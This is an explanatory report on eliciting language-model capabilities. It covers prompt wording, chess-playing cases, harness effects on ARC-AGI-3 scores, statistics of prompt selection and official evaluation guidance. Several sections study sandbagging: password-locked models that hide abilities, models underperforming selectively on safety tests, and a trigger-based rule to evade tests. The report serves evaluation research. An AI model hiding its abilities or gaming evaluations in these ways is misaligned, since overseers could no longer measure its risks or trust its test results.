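Enthusiasts often say that people who get poor results from a model are using it wrongly, and they are partly right. Stating the desired behaviour helps, and users who know their subject seem to get more out of coding agents. But none of these studies had sceptics and enthusiasts write requests for the same tasks, so we can't say how much of their disagreement comes from prompting. We can still compare the effect of prompting with the effects of other differences between the two groups.

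The standard of success looks like the largest of these. In the table above, going from novice to a higher level of expertise adds 13 to 18 points on either measure, while changing the measure for the same sessions moves the result by about 60 points. Few users apply a standard quite as strict as the first row, because a session can succeed without leaving firm evidence in the log. But one developer may count a useful first draft as a success while another counts only code that is ready to ship, so they could disagree about whether the agent did its job in the same session.

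People's judgments also depend on the kind of work they give a model. In the SWE-chat data, users objected to the agent's work on 74% of prompts about the visible parts of websites and apps, compared with about 46% of prompts overall. Someone who mostly uses an agent to design pages could easily have a lower opinion of it than a colleague who mostly asks it to explain code. In Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced users, differences in the work explained roughly two points of the original 5-point gap.

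People also use different models under the same brand name. According to *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), free users of the two most popular chat assistants currently get Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Paying Claude users can choose among all its model classes, and in February 2026 they used Opus, the most capable, for 51% of their conversations. In SWE-Clar, the test based on freelance jobs, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate was 18 points below GPT-6 Astra's. That gap is almost three times the average loss that Kim and colleagues found with sparse requests, though the two tests are too different to compare exactly.

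An opinion can also be out of date. Between the April and September releases of SWE-chat, the share of agents' code that developers kept rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Better models may account for only part of the increase, because the later release covers more than three times as many projects and a different mix of agents. Still, a developer who gave up on an agent in the spring, even for good reason, may be wrong about its successor.

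Even when the request is the weak point, the user may not know enough to improve it, so "prompts badly" can be the wrong description. Owen knows what parse_date should return and could add it in five words. But a patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter can't fix the message by writing it more carefully, and neither can a novice who doesn't yet know what the program should do. They would need the model to ask them questions, which Claude Code did in about 3% of turns.

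## What prompting can and cannot show about a capability

If Owen concluded from his failures that the model can't repair date functions, Ruth could prove him wrong by showing him one of her working repairs. But if Ruth had failed too, Owen could still have been wrong, because another request might have worked.

### Success and failure as evidence

Reliable success shows that a model has an ability, provided that luck and leaked answers can't explain it, but a failure shows only that this attempt did not elicit it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability (performance) from possessing it (competence). A model exhibits a capability when it does well on a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt, one that doesn't itself supply the ability, would make it do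 so. For translating single French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not. Showing that a model does not possess a capability is hard, since there may be a better prompt that nobody has found.

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people noticed that a failure with one kind of prompt did not settle what the model could do. Greenblatt and colleagues cite early work on this problem, including the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and a 2021 post by the pseudonymous writer Janus, *List sorting does not play well with few-shot*. A few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples, and the two titles suggest that such examples could help with one task and be the wrong approach to another.

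Luck is fairly easy to rule out as the explanation for a high score. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions will get 40 or more right less than once in a thousand attempts. But an evaluator who tries 200 prompts on that model has about a 13% chance of seeing such a score at least once, so the highest-scoring prompt needs a second test on new questions.

New questions also guard against leaked answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, generates its chess puzzles from simulated games. The first six full moves are random, and then Stockfish, a standard chess program, plays on at a randomly chosen strength. Epoch keeps positions where the player missed the single best move, and drops those where that move is an obvious capture. A model that solves many of these puzzles is unlikely to be recalling published answers.

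Repeated failures can be stronger evidence than one that a model lacks an ability, but only if the attempts really differ. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that any one approach would reveal it 30% of the time if the model had it. One failure lowers the 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 1) = 41%. Five independent failures lower it to 0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 1) = 14%. Five rewordings that share the same flaw count as one attempt, so the figure stays at 41%.

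The weak point in this calculation is the 30% figure. Evaluators rarely know the true value, and their estimates may be badly wrong, as the history of chess-playing language models shows.

### How chat models came to look bad at chess

In September 2023, Carlini, a computer scientist, described how he got a language model to play good chess by formatting the game as a published record. The prompt began with a header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, with ratings of 2900 and 2800, followed by the first move, "1. e4". The model continued with "e5". Carlini added each new move to the record and asked for the next word. Over a few dozen games, the model played very well even in positions that had never occurred online, so it could not have been copying known games move by move.

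This approach suits a model that continues documents, because the most likely continuation of a grandmaster's game is a good move. Chat models are designed for conversation. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 could play legally for about 30 moves if every message included the full record of the game, but not without it. With GPT-4, including the record made much less difference.

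*Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a forum post from a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24, measured how the prompt affected the chess play of gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model. Among prompts that almost always produced something formatted as a chess move, the best led to illegal moves about 5% of the time and the worst a little over 25%. The related gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues text instead of chatting, made illegal moves 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black. With its best prompts, the chat model's legal moves were about as good as the instruct model's. Much of its apparent weakness at chess was therefore a failure to produce legal moves.

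Some changes that looked trivial had large effects. Repeating the instruction after the list of moves helped a great deal, and adding three sample outputs did a lot of harm. One sample used incorrect chess notation ("aRxd3#" instead of "Raxd3#"), and none came with a position, which may be why the samples didn't help.

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight brought the puzzle to a wider audience. As Rauno, in *Rauno's Shortform*, recounts, Dynomight had 13 models play Stockfish at its lowest difficulty, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than all the others. Dynomight offered four possible explanations:

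- Large base models can play chess, but training them to follow instructions destroys the ability.
- OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
- Some model designs suit chess better than others.
- Different types of training data compete with each other.

One reader pointed out that Dynomight had given base models an instruction, although such models usually do better with text to continue. A commenter on Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) objected to limiting the models to legal moves. If Stockfish had listed the legal moves with the best first, a model that tended to pick early entries would have looked like a strong player. The commenter was only speculating, but an evaluator has to rule out this sort of leak before counting a success.

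A week later, Dynomight had a partial answer. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) reports that better prompts made GPT-4o, a chat model, play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two changes that helped most were including three examples that paired an input with a valid move, and having the model repeat all the moves so far before adding its own.

Three examples are too few to teach a model chess, and repeating the moves adds no information, because the moves were already in the prompt. GPT-4o must therefore have already had most of the ability when it was losing. This also counts against the first explanation, that instruction training destroyed the ability, at least for GPT-4o.

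The result is weaker evidence about models from other developers, none of which had shown any talent for chess. Willison suggests that training data may explain the difference. OpenAI disclosed in a 2023 paper that GPT-4's training data included chess games in the standard record format, and only those of players rated 1800 or higher. If other developers used few such games, their models probably lacked the ability, and their failure would be better evidence of inability than GPT-4o's. But those developers have not described their data, so this is only an inference.

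Saplin, in *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, found that simple prompting never led to a completed game and that longer prompts didn't help. Longer prompts are a natural thing to try, and it would have been easy to stop there, but other kinds of changes did work for GPT-4o.

### Whether fine-tuning settles the matter

If a model keeps failing, an evaluator can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. This can compensate for a bad prompt because the model learns from the examples what the evaluator wants.

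The earlier experiments with gpt-3.5-turbo suggest that fine-tuning doesn't always remove the effect of the prompt. The experimenters trained the model separately for each prompt to choose good moves. When a prompt gave the whole game in one block of text, training removed most of the differences between instructions. But when the same moves were given as alternating messages from two players, the trained model still made clearly more illegal moves. In both formats, the chat model made illegal moves more often than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

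The post concludes that the result of fine-tuning a model with one format is little evidence of its best performance with another. Commenters reasonably thought the title overstated the findings. The experimenters may not have trained the model for long enough, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service may make only light changes to a model. GPT-3.5 had also probably seen a huge number of chess games in one notation, which would make chess unusually sensitive to format. The experiment shows that a single fine-tuning run can fall short of what a model can do, but not that a determined effort at fine-tuning would.

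### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

Evaluators can't tell how much an elicitation method misses unless they know what there was to find. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a weak one otherwise. For a task x, the training examples were:

- x → the weak model's answer
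- password + x + password → the strong model's answer

The score with the password then shows what the model can do. The experimenters tried to reach that score without using the password, and the remaining shortfall was the elicitation gap.

For coding, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate one with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password. Fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics. Recovering it on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a whole solution contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

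The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised scores above Llama's own level, but the scores often stayed far below those reached with the password, however many solutions the experimenters used. The experimenters point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, because Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

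When good examples were unavailable, the experimenters let the model practise. In each round, it attempted 640 problems and was trained on its 64 best attempts. This works only if some attempts succeed. If the locked model solves 5% of problems, the first round yields about 32 correct solutions. If it solves 0.1%, the first round yields no correct solutions to reinforce about half the time. In line with this, practice recovered most of the hidden ability in coding but did worse in mathematics, where the weak model that the locked one imitated was very bad.

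In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that don't change the model's weights (its learned numbers). They tested ordinary password-locked models and a tougher kind they made by "circuit-breaking". According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which uses both kinds, password-locking trains only the model's output, while circuit-breaking also trains its internal activations to differ when the password is missing.

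On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but activation steering, which adds numbers to the activations as the model runs, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. An evaluator who had tried only prompts would have found that these models could answer multiple-choice questions, but would have wrongly concluded that they could not program.

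Answer length may explain much of the contrast, though the experiment did not isolate it. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so a prompt has to overcome the lock only once. A program might run to 200 tokens, and the locked behaviour could return at any of them. If a prompt had a 99% chance of overcoming the lock at each token, it would succeed 99% of the time on a one-token answer but only 13% on a 200-token program. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and a long answer gives the model more tokens to learn from. Long answers could therefore make prompting harder and fine-tuning easier, which would also fit the earlier result that a single example could unlock coding but not MMLU.

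Hidden abilities might be harder to recover in practice than in these experiments. When Greenblatt and colleagues built the password lock into very small models from the start of training, unlocking them took two to four times as much data as when they added it afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals or reasoning of their own. Testing a method on locked models can therefore reveal a weakness, but the method could pass and still miss an ability hidden in another way.

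### When elicitation can put a limit on risk

To assess safety, evaluators often want to know the most a model could do in use. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines when a test can establish that upper limit. A model might do more in use than in the test for two reasons, which call for different arguments.

One reason users might succeed where testers failed is that they may be better at getting results from the model. If the testers are at least as skilled and numerous as the people they stand in for, those people probably won't do better. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model and are likely to be more skilled.

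However, no team can match the efforts of everyone who might work on a published model for years. The comparison assumes that the model and the methods for using it stay the same. Any developer can repeat the test as methods improve. If the results show a dangerous capability, a developer who keeps the model on secure servers can respond, but one who has released the weights can't recall the copies.

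The other reason is that the model itself may behave differently in use. It might underperform on the test because it imitates an average person, because training has made it averse to harmful tasks, or because it is sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability). Adding testers won't necessarily fix this. The developer can prompt a version trained to follow all instructions, including harmful ones, or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task.

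| Method | What has to be true for the result to be a limit |
|---|---|
| Prompting a model trained to follow all instructions | The developer has thought of the likely kinds of underperformance, general training has removed most of them, and the rest are unlikely |
| Fine-tuning on the specific task | Underperformance in the test would also appear in the training tasks, the training would penalise it, and the penalty would remove it |

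Prompting takes less work than training a separate model for each test, since testers can reuse the same model. A general aversion to harm would appear in many training tasks, so developers could train it away. But a model that underperformed only on a few important safety tests might never do so in ordinary training, and prompting would not reveal the problem. Redwood Research thought that models available when it wrote were probably not capable of underperforming so selectively. That judgement needs new evidence for each generation of models.

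Fine-tuning can miss targeted underperformance too. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test half, which the model was not trained on. A random split is therefore reassuring only when there are many similar tasks.

The training signal may also be poor, because people may be unable to demonstrate the best approach, especially if no person would use it. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent to work like a person might make it worse. A model might even recognise that it did not write the demonstrations, imitate them during training, and still underperform when it writes its own answers.

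Redwood Research therefore recommends testing the elicitation method on models with deliberately hidden abilities, as Greenblatt and colleagues did. This gives better evidence when the abilities are hidden in more varied ways. Even then, researchers can only check for abilities they know how to bring out, so the method could miss one that nobody has observed.

### When fine-tuning teaches the ability

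A good score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model had the ability before. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on chess positions paired with the best move, and it reached a rating of 1788, about the level of a good club player. Training on good moves is an obvious way to teach chess, so the rating doesn't show that the original model already had that skill.

Limiting the training data can help show whether the examples taught a model an ability or revealed one it already had. A single solved problem can't contain the knowledge needed to solve thousands of others, so when training on one restores most of a model's coding performance, the ability was almost certainly there already. An evaluator could strengthen this argument by giving the same examples to a model known to lack the ability. If that model stays weak, the examples are probably not teaching the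 skill.

Another reply is to train on one subject and test on another. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others completely, even when each area had its own password. Results on MMLU varied more by subject. Training on material they had not locked was much less effective, so the choice of subject still matters.

Both precautions can cause a test to miss an ability the model has. With few examples, the training may be too weak to bring the ability out. If the training tasks differ too much from the test, the model may do well on them and still underperform on the test. Redwood Research describes the opposite danger, that training teaches the model something new, with the example of a model trained to evade safety tests whenever it sees the year 2024. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn that rule, so success after direct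 training would be almost no evidence of what the model could do before.

For some decisions, it doesn't matter whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it. If a developer publishes a model's weights and fine-tuning it on 50 examples is enough to make it dangerous, anyone with those examples can do so. The difference matters more when users can only send prompts, because they can use only the abilities the model already has.

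### Telling the causes of failure apart

A low score can come from a badly phrased request, a missing ability or deliberate underperformance. Different tests separate them, as the table shows.

| Test | Badly phrased request | Missing ability | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the missing facts or change the format | Score rises | Little change | May stay low |
| Fine-tune on a few good examples, then test on different problems | Usually rises | Little change | Rose sharply in password-locked models |
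| Compare easy and hard problems | Errors often fit another reading of the request | More errors on harder problems | May fail easy problems while solving harder ones |
| Compare with guessing on multiple-choice questions | Varies | Close to guessing | May fall well below guessing |

Changing the request comes first because it takes the least effort. If adding "it should return None" to the request turns a failed parse_date repair into a working one, the evaluator can stop there. If the repair still fails, the next things to try are a few examples and a different format, since those improved GPT-4o's chess play.

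Scores far below chance are unusually informative. A model guessing at random should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right. It would get 5 or fewer less than once in a million attempts, so a score that low means something is systematically lowering the score. The cause could be a fault in the scoring, such as an answer key shifted by one letter, so the evaluator should check for that before attributing the score to the model.

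A model that underperforms skilfully would avoid such an obvious pattern. It could aim for the score of a slightly weaker model and get the hardest questions wrong first. Redwood Research argues that this would be difficult to do consistently. If the model underperforms on only a few tasks, those results will look odd beside the rest. If it underperforms on many, its developers will probably train the behaviour away while trying to improve the model. Underperformance is harder to detect in abilities that nobody knows how to predict, such as how well a model could fool a monitor that reads its activations, because a low score wouldn't surprise anyone.

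If the score stays low through all these tests, the most likely explanation is that the model lacks the ability, especially if the same methods recover hidden abilities in similar models and the training data gave the model little chance to learn the task. A stronger claim needs more evidence than is usually available. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, for example, tested only ten models with one team of investigators. All the deliberately underperforming models came from the same base model, and several promising techniques succeeded only after the team knew which models were which.

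## How evaluators choose and report prompts

Evaluators cannot try every prompt, so they must decide which to use and when to stop looking for better ones. The right decision depends on what they want to learn.

Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities need a model's score with the best prompt they can find. To forecast users' experience, they need its score with prompts typical of ordinary use. To compare models, they need a rule for choosing prompts that favors no model.

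*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives similar advice on behalf of ten members, including the United States, the European Union and the UK. It says evaluators should always mark models' answers in the same way, but that how strictly they should standardise the prompts depends on the purpose.

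### One prompt for every model, or equal effort on each

Evaluators disagree about whether a fair comparison means giving every model the same prompt or spending the same effort on finding a good prompt for each. The two rules can favour different models.

| | Prompt developed on model A | Prompt developed on model B | Average of the two | Model's own best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
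| Model B | 58% | 74% | 66% | 74% |

Model A wins by 12 points when every model gets the first prompt, but loses by 14 when they all get the second. A shared prompt is easy to check and repeat, but it may suit the model its writer had in mind. Averaging over many prompts makes the result depend less on the choice of prompt, though the models may still rank differently on real requests, as they did in *RealSWE*.

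Equal effort in prompting each model is hard to define. It could mean equal hours, equal numbers of prompts or equal spending, and an evaluator who has worked with model A for a year has already put more of all three into that model. One reasonable arrangement would be to let each developer submit a prompt for its own model, tuned on the same practice tasks under the same limits. An independent evaluator would then run those prompts, and one shared prompt, on tasks that no developer had seen.

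### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Its score compares a model's efficiency with that of human players. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, originally tested all models with one system prompt and no custom scaffold (which it calls a harness).

OpenAI objected to this set-up after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, a method called compaction. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about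 a sixth as much text.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same basic interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the Semi-Private set, which is separate from the public games.

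| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%, and the higher one cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Oddly, in the Standard harness, no reasoning beat low reasoning by almost 18 points. One guess is that a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes, which carry over to the next move.

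The two set-ups differ in what the model can see of its own earlier work, and the gap appeared without any rewording of the request. An evaluator could have tried fifty wordings in the Standard harness, reported a thorough search, and still missed most of the 37-point difference.

Both scores are useful. ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should manage with the plain interface, which also allows a like-for-like comparison between developers. OpenAI recommends settings that match its products. It has an obvious interest in doing so, but those settings probably give a better idea of what its customers will get. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with clear labels.

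The labels matter because people compare scores across set-ups. TNW reports that the comparison that spread after the launch was Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and admits that its own coverage made the same mistaken comparison. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, about 55 points instead of 92.

### A procedure for choosing prompts

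The following procedure suits measuring a model's score with its best prompt on tasks with known correct results. It draws on METR's guidelines and on the experiments with wording and missing facts.

1. Fix the information content. List every fact that the model will receive, such as "parse_date should return None on an empty string", and put all of them in every version of the request.
2. Write several wordings. They should differ in ways that have mattered before, such as format, the order of the material and whether the request contains an explicit command. A second person checks that they all ask for the same thing.
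3. Split the tasks into development tasks and held-out tasks before running anything. Near-duplicates belong in the same half, or the held-out tasks won't really be new.
4. Tune on the development tasks. Run the wordings, read the failures, fix what seems fixable and repeat.
5. Freeze the chosen prompt and run it on the held-out tasks, with a token budget and a number of runs set in advance.
6. Read the failures for signs that the model misunderstood the request, and read some successes too.
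7. Report the spread of scores across wordings and the effort spent on the search.

The first step precedes the others because missing facts can outweigh any effect of wording. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. In one, a user whose online checkout keeps timing out asks for "a retry module to pay again". The software must also charge each customer only once, and timed-out payments have usually gone through. The user hasn't realised this, but an agent could learn it from the payment records.

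When Liu and colleagues replaced the full specification with a partial instruction like that one, the success rates of eight frontier models fell by 53 to 67 points. The study's design explains much of this drop, since a task counts as a success only if all five requirements are met, and the partial instructions cover at most two. Still, two evaluators who think they are testing the same task could get very different scores if one gives the model a few more facts.

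In that study, models also met more of the requirements when the system prompt told them to treat the user's words as evidence about the goal and to investigate the project. The share they met was 16 to 34 percentage points higher than when they were told to take the words literally, although the literal version was a deliberately weak baseline that forbade them to infer anything. The result is still a good reason to publish the system prompt along with the request.

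### When to stop tuning, and which failures to repair

The fourth step could go on forever, so it needs a stopping rule. METR divides failures into three kinds. Spurious failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy fix that works on almost any task. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs have an easy fix that could worsen performance on other tasks. For example, an agent might check its work so carefully that it runs out of budget, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

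Under METR's rule, the evaluator fixes all spurious failures on the development tasks and works on the other major types of failure. The evaluator can stop when none of those remain, or after dealing with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing.

METR also lets the evaluator correct for spurious failures on the held-out tasks, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the task as a success. These corrections can only raise the score. That makes sense when the danger is underestimating a model, but it would bias a comparison if the evaluator searched one model's failures for spurious ones more thoroughly than another's. In a comparison, every model should get the same repairs and a fresh run on the affected tasks.

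Some patterns in the results suggest a problem with the request. METR's guidelines describe very uneven scores on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, as a possible sign that the task can be read in several plausible ways. Failure on easy tasks can be a sign of poor elicitation. If a model scores much higher on development tasks than on held-out tasks, the prompt may fit the development tasks too closely.

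Successes need checking as well. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in the benchmark τ-bench, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the marking counted doing nothing as correct. An evaluator who tunes a prompt against such a test could end up choosing one that makes the agent give up. Zhu and colleagues recommend inspecting odd results in a pilot run and using an automatic solver to show that the tasks are set up correctly.

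### Why the best of ten prompts looks better than it is

Picking the highest-scoring prompt also picks good luck. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on 100 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 50%. Chance alone makes each score vary around 50 with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks.

If the errors are independent, the highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring prompt can therefore be expected to score about 58% (50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7), even though it is no better than the others. The chance that at least one prompt scores 60% or more is about 25%.

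The error grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of tasks. This table gives the expected score of the best prompt when every prompt has a true rate of 50%.

| Prompts tried | 100 tasks | 400 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.8% | 51.4% | 50.9% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 56.3% | 54.0% |

The errors usually aren't independent, because all the prompts are tested on the same tasks. If the tasks happen to be easy, every score rises together, which doesn't separate the prompts. With a correlation of 0.75 between the prompts' errors, the expected excess on 100 tasks would halve, from 7.7 points to about 3.8.

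Fresh tasks remove the error because the luck that made one prompt win does not carry over to them. The winning prompt's expected score on 100 new tasks is its true rate, 50%. Rerunning the old tasks is not enough, because the model's answers may vary but a wording that happens to suit those tasks will keep its advantage.

The held-out score is still noisy. If the true success rate is 50%, the score will fall between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. It is also unbiased only the first time the held-out tasks are used, because an evaluator who tunes the prompt after a disappointing result and retests on the same tasks has begun to use them to choose the prompt too.

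Tuning is still useful. If nine prompts had a true success rate of 50% and a tenth had 60%, a trial on 100 tasks would pick the tenth about two times in three. The held-out tasks then give a fair estimate of the chosen prompt's success rate.

Choosing the best prompt separately for each task inflates the score much further. If ten prompts each succeed independently on 50% of tasks, at least one succeeds on 1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9% of them. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions would get credit for 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94%. Testing on fresh tasks can't correct this, because evaluators don't know which prompt to use on a new task until they have scored the answers.

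The any-of-ten figure is useful for estimating how often someone succeeds if they can make ten attempts and recognise a success. An attacker looking for a working exploit may be able to do this, because they can run each one to see if it works, but a patient who gets ten different diagnoses usually can't tell which is right.

Chance also widens the spread of scores across prompts. If ten equally good prompts were each tested on 100 tasks, with independent errors, the best and worst scores would differ by about 15 points. Suppose the ten scores have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 5. Because variances add, the real differences between prompts have a standard deviation of about √(6.4² − 5²) = 4 points. An evaluator who reported the raw spread would make the model look more sensitive to wording than it is.

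A useful report can be short. For a coding test, it might read: "We tried ten wordings of the prompt, all containing the same facts. The model solved between 43 and 58 of 100 development tasks, depending on the wording. With the best wording, it solved 51 of 100 new tasks, with a 95% interval of 41% to 61%. Two people spent 12 hours on tuning. The model had a command line and one attempt per task." The report should also include the final prompt, the reasoning setting and the marking rules.

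### Sampling by request style

To measure how well a model performs in typical use, evaluators need real requests or close imitations of them. A simple random sample of requests is unbiased, but it may include too few requests of an uncommon kind to show whether the model handles them.

Baek and colleagues argue that benchmarks should sample by style of request as well as topic. Long, diffuse requests, which rarely got a direct answer, made up about one in six advice requests in WildChat but only about one in nine across all three of their collections. Evaluators therefore have to base the share of each style on requests from the product's own users.

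To sample by style, an evaluator sorts a large set of real requests into styles and records each style's share of the total. The evaluator then tests the model on enough requests of each style to get a usable score, and averages the scores, weighting each by its style's share.

| Style | Share of real requests | True success rate | Requests in a proportional sample | Requests in a stratified sample |
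|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 60% | 80% | 120 | 80 |
| Short and vague | 30% | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Long and diffuse | 10% | 30% | 20 | 60 |

The typical-use score is 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 69%. With only 20 long, diffuse requests, the standard error for that group is about 10 points, so the company could easily mistake a 30% success rate for 45%. With 60, it falls to about 6 points, while the standard error for the overall score rises only from 3.1 to 3.3. The company must still weight the results by typical use, because the stratified sample overrepresents difficult requests and its plain average would be 59%.

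The boundaries between the styles are not sharp. When Baek and colleagues regrouped resampled data, the new groups agreed only moderately with the original ones, at 0.55 on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement. This does little harm to the weighted average, as long as the same rule sorts both the logs and the test sample. Using the groups to tell an individual user that the model fails people of their type would be riskier.

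Marking replies to logged prompts is a bigger problem, because logs rarely show what the user wanted. Evaluators can start from tasks with known results and rewrite each in the common styles, leaving out the facts that users of that style usually leave out. This depends on the rewrites being realistic. Evaluators can also ask a sample of users whether the reply met their need, though users may not notice mistakes.

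### What official guidance requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has the most formal demands. It covers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Those who sign it agree to use elicitation that is at least state of the art when they test for serious risks, with methods such as prompt engineering, tools, scaffolds, extra computing power and fine-tuning. They must at least match two things:

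- the ability of relevant attackers to get results from the model
- the tools and scaffolds that the model is likely to have in real use.

Testers must also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version (one trained not to refuse), if one exists. They need enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. Its glossary lists varying the strength of prompts, keeping training and test data apart, and repeating tests under different conditions as ways to show that a result is sound.

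The EU's Code of Practice doesn't say how many prompts to try or how to choose among them. Its "state of the art" standard also changes over time, and two competent teams could disagree about whether a week of prompt-writing meets it. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

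The UK's AI Security Institute has a checklist for its own researchers. It includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, looking for glaring failures, working through prompting techniques that might help, and keeping test data from leaking into the tuning. Researchers also record which methods worked and which failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failed ones. The institute relates the amount of elicitation to particular attackers, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. This suggests reporting several scores, perhaps one for a novice with a chat window and another for a funded team.

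In guidelines published in March 2024, METR asks evaluators to read every held-out run that fell short of the best possible score and explain in the final report why it failed. Evaluators should also state that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. METR calls the guidelines informed guesses. At publication, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation under them.

Under the International Network's guidance, evaluators who tune a prompt should also record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guidance mainly covers automated tests of models that answer questions, not tests of agents. It builds on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft American guidance that was open for comment until March 2026. Evaluators could go further and commit to a plan before they see any results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell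 and colleagues, offers a protocol for this kind of preregistration.

### What laboratories disclose

Developers publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers report about elicitation in several of these cards, using the EU Code as the standard. Here, "CBRN" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

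| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Revised after study of failures in CBRN tests | Adapted "where relevant", tests not specified | Engineered for CBRN and cyber tests |
| Attempts | Up to 5 in long-form virology tests | Up to 12 in cyber tests | 10 to 50 in cyber tests, 50 in tests of deception |
| Tools | CBRN and cyber tests | Cyber tests | Cyber tests |
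| Helpful-only versions | CBRN tests | Used "where relevant", tests not specified | None listed |

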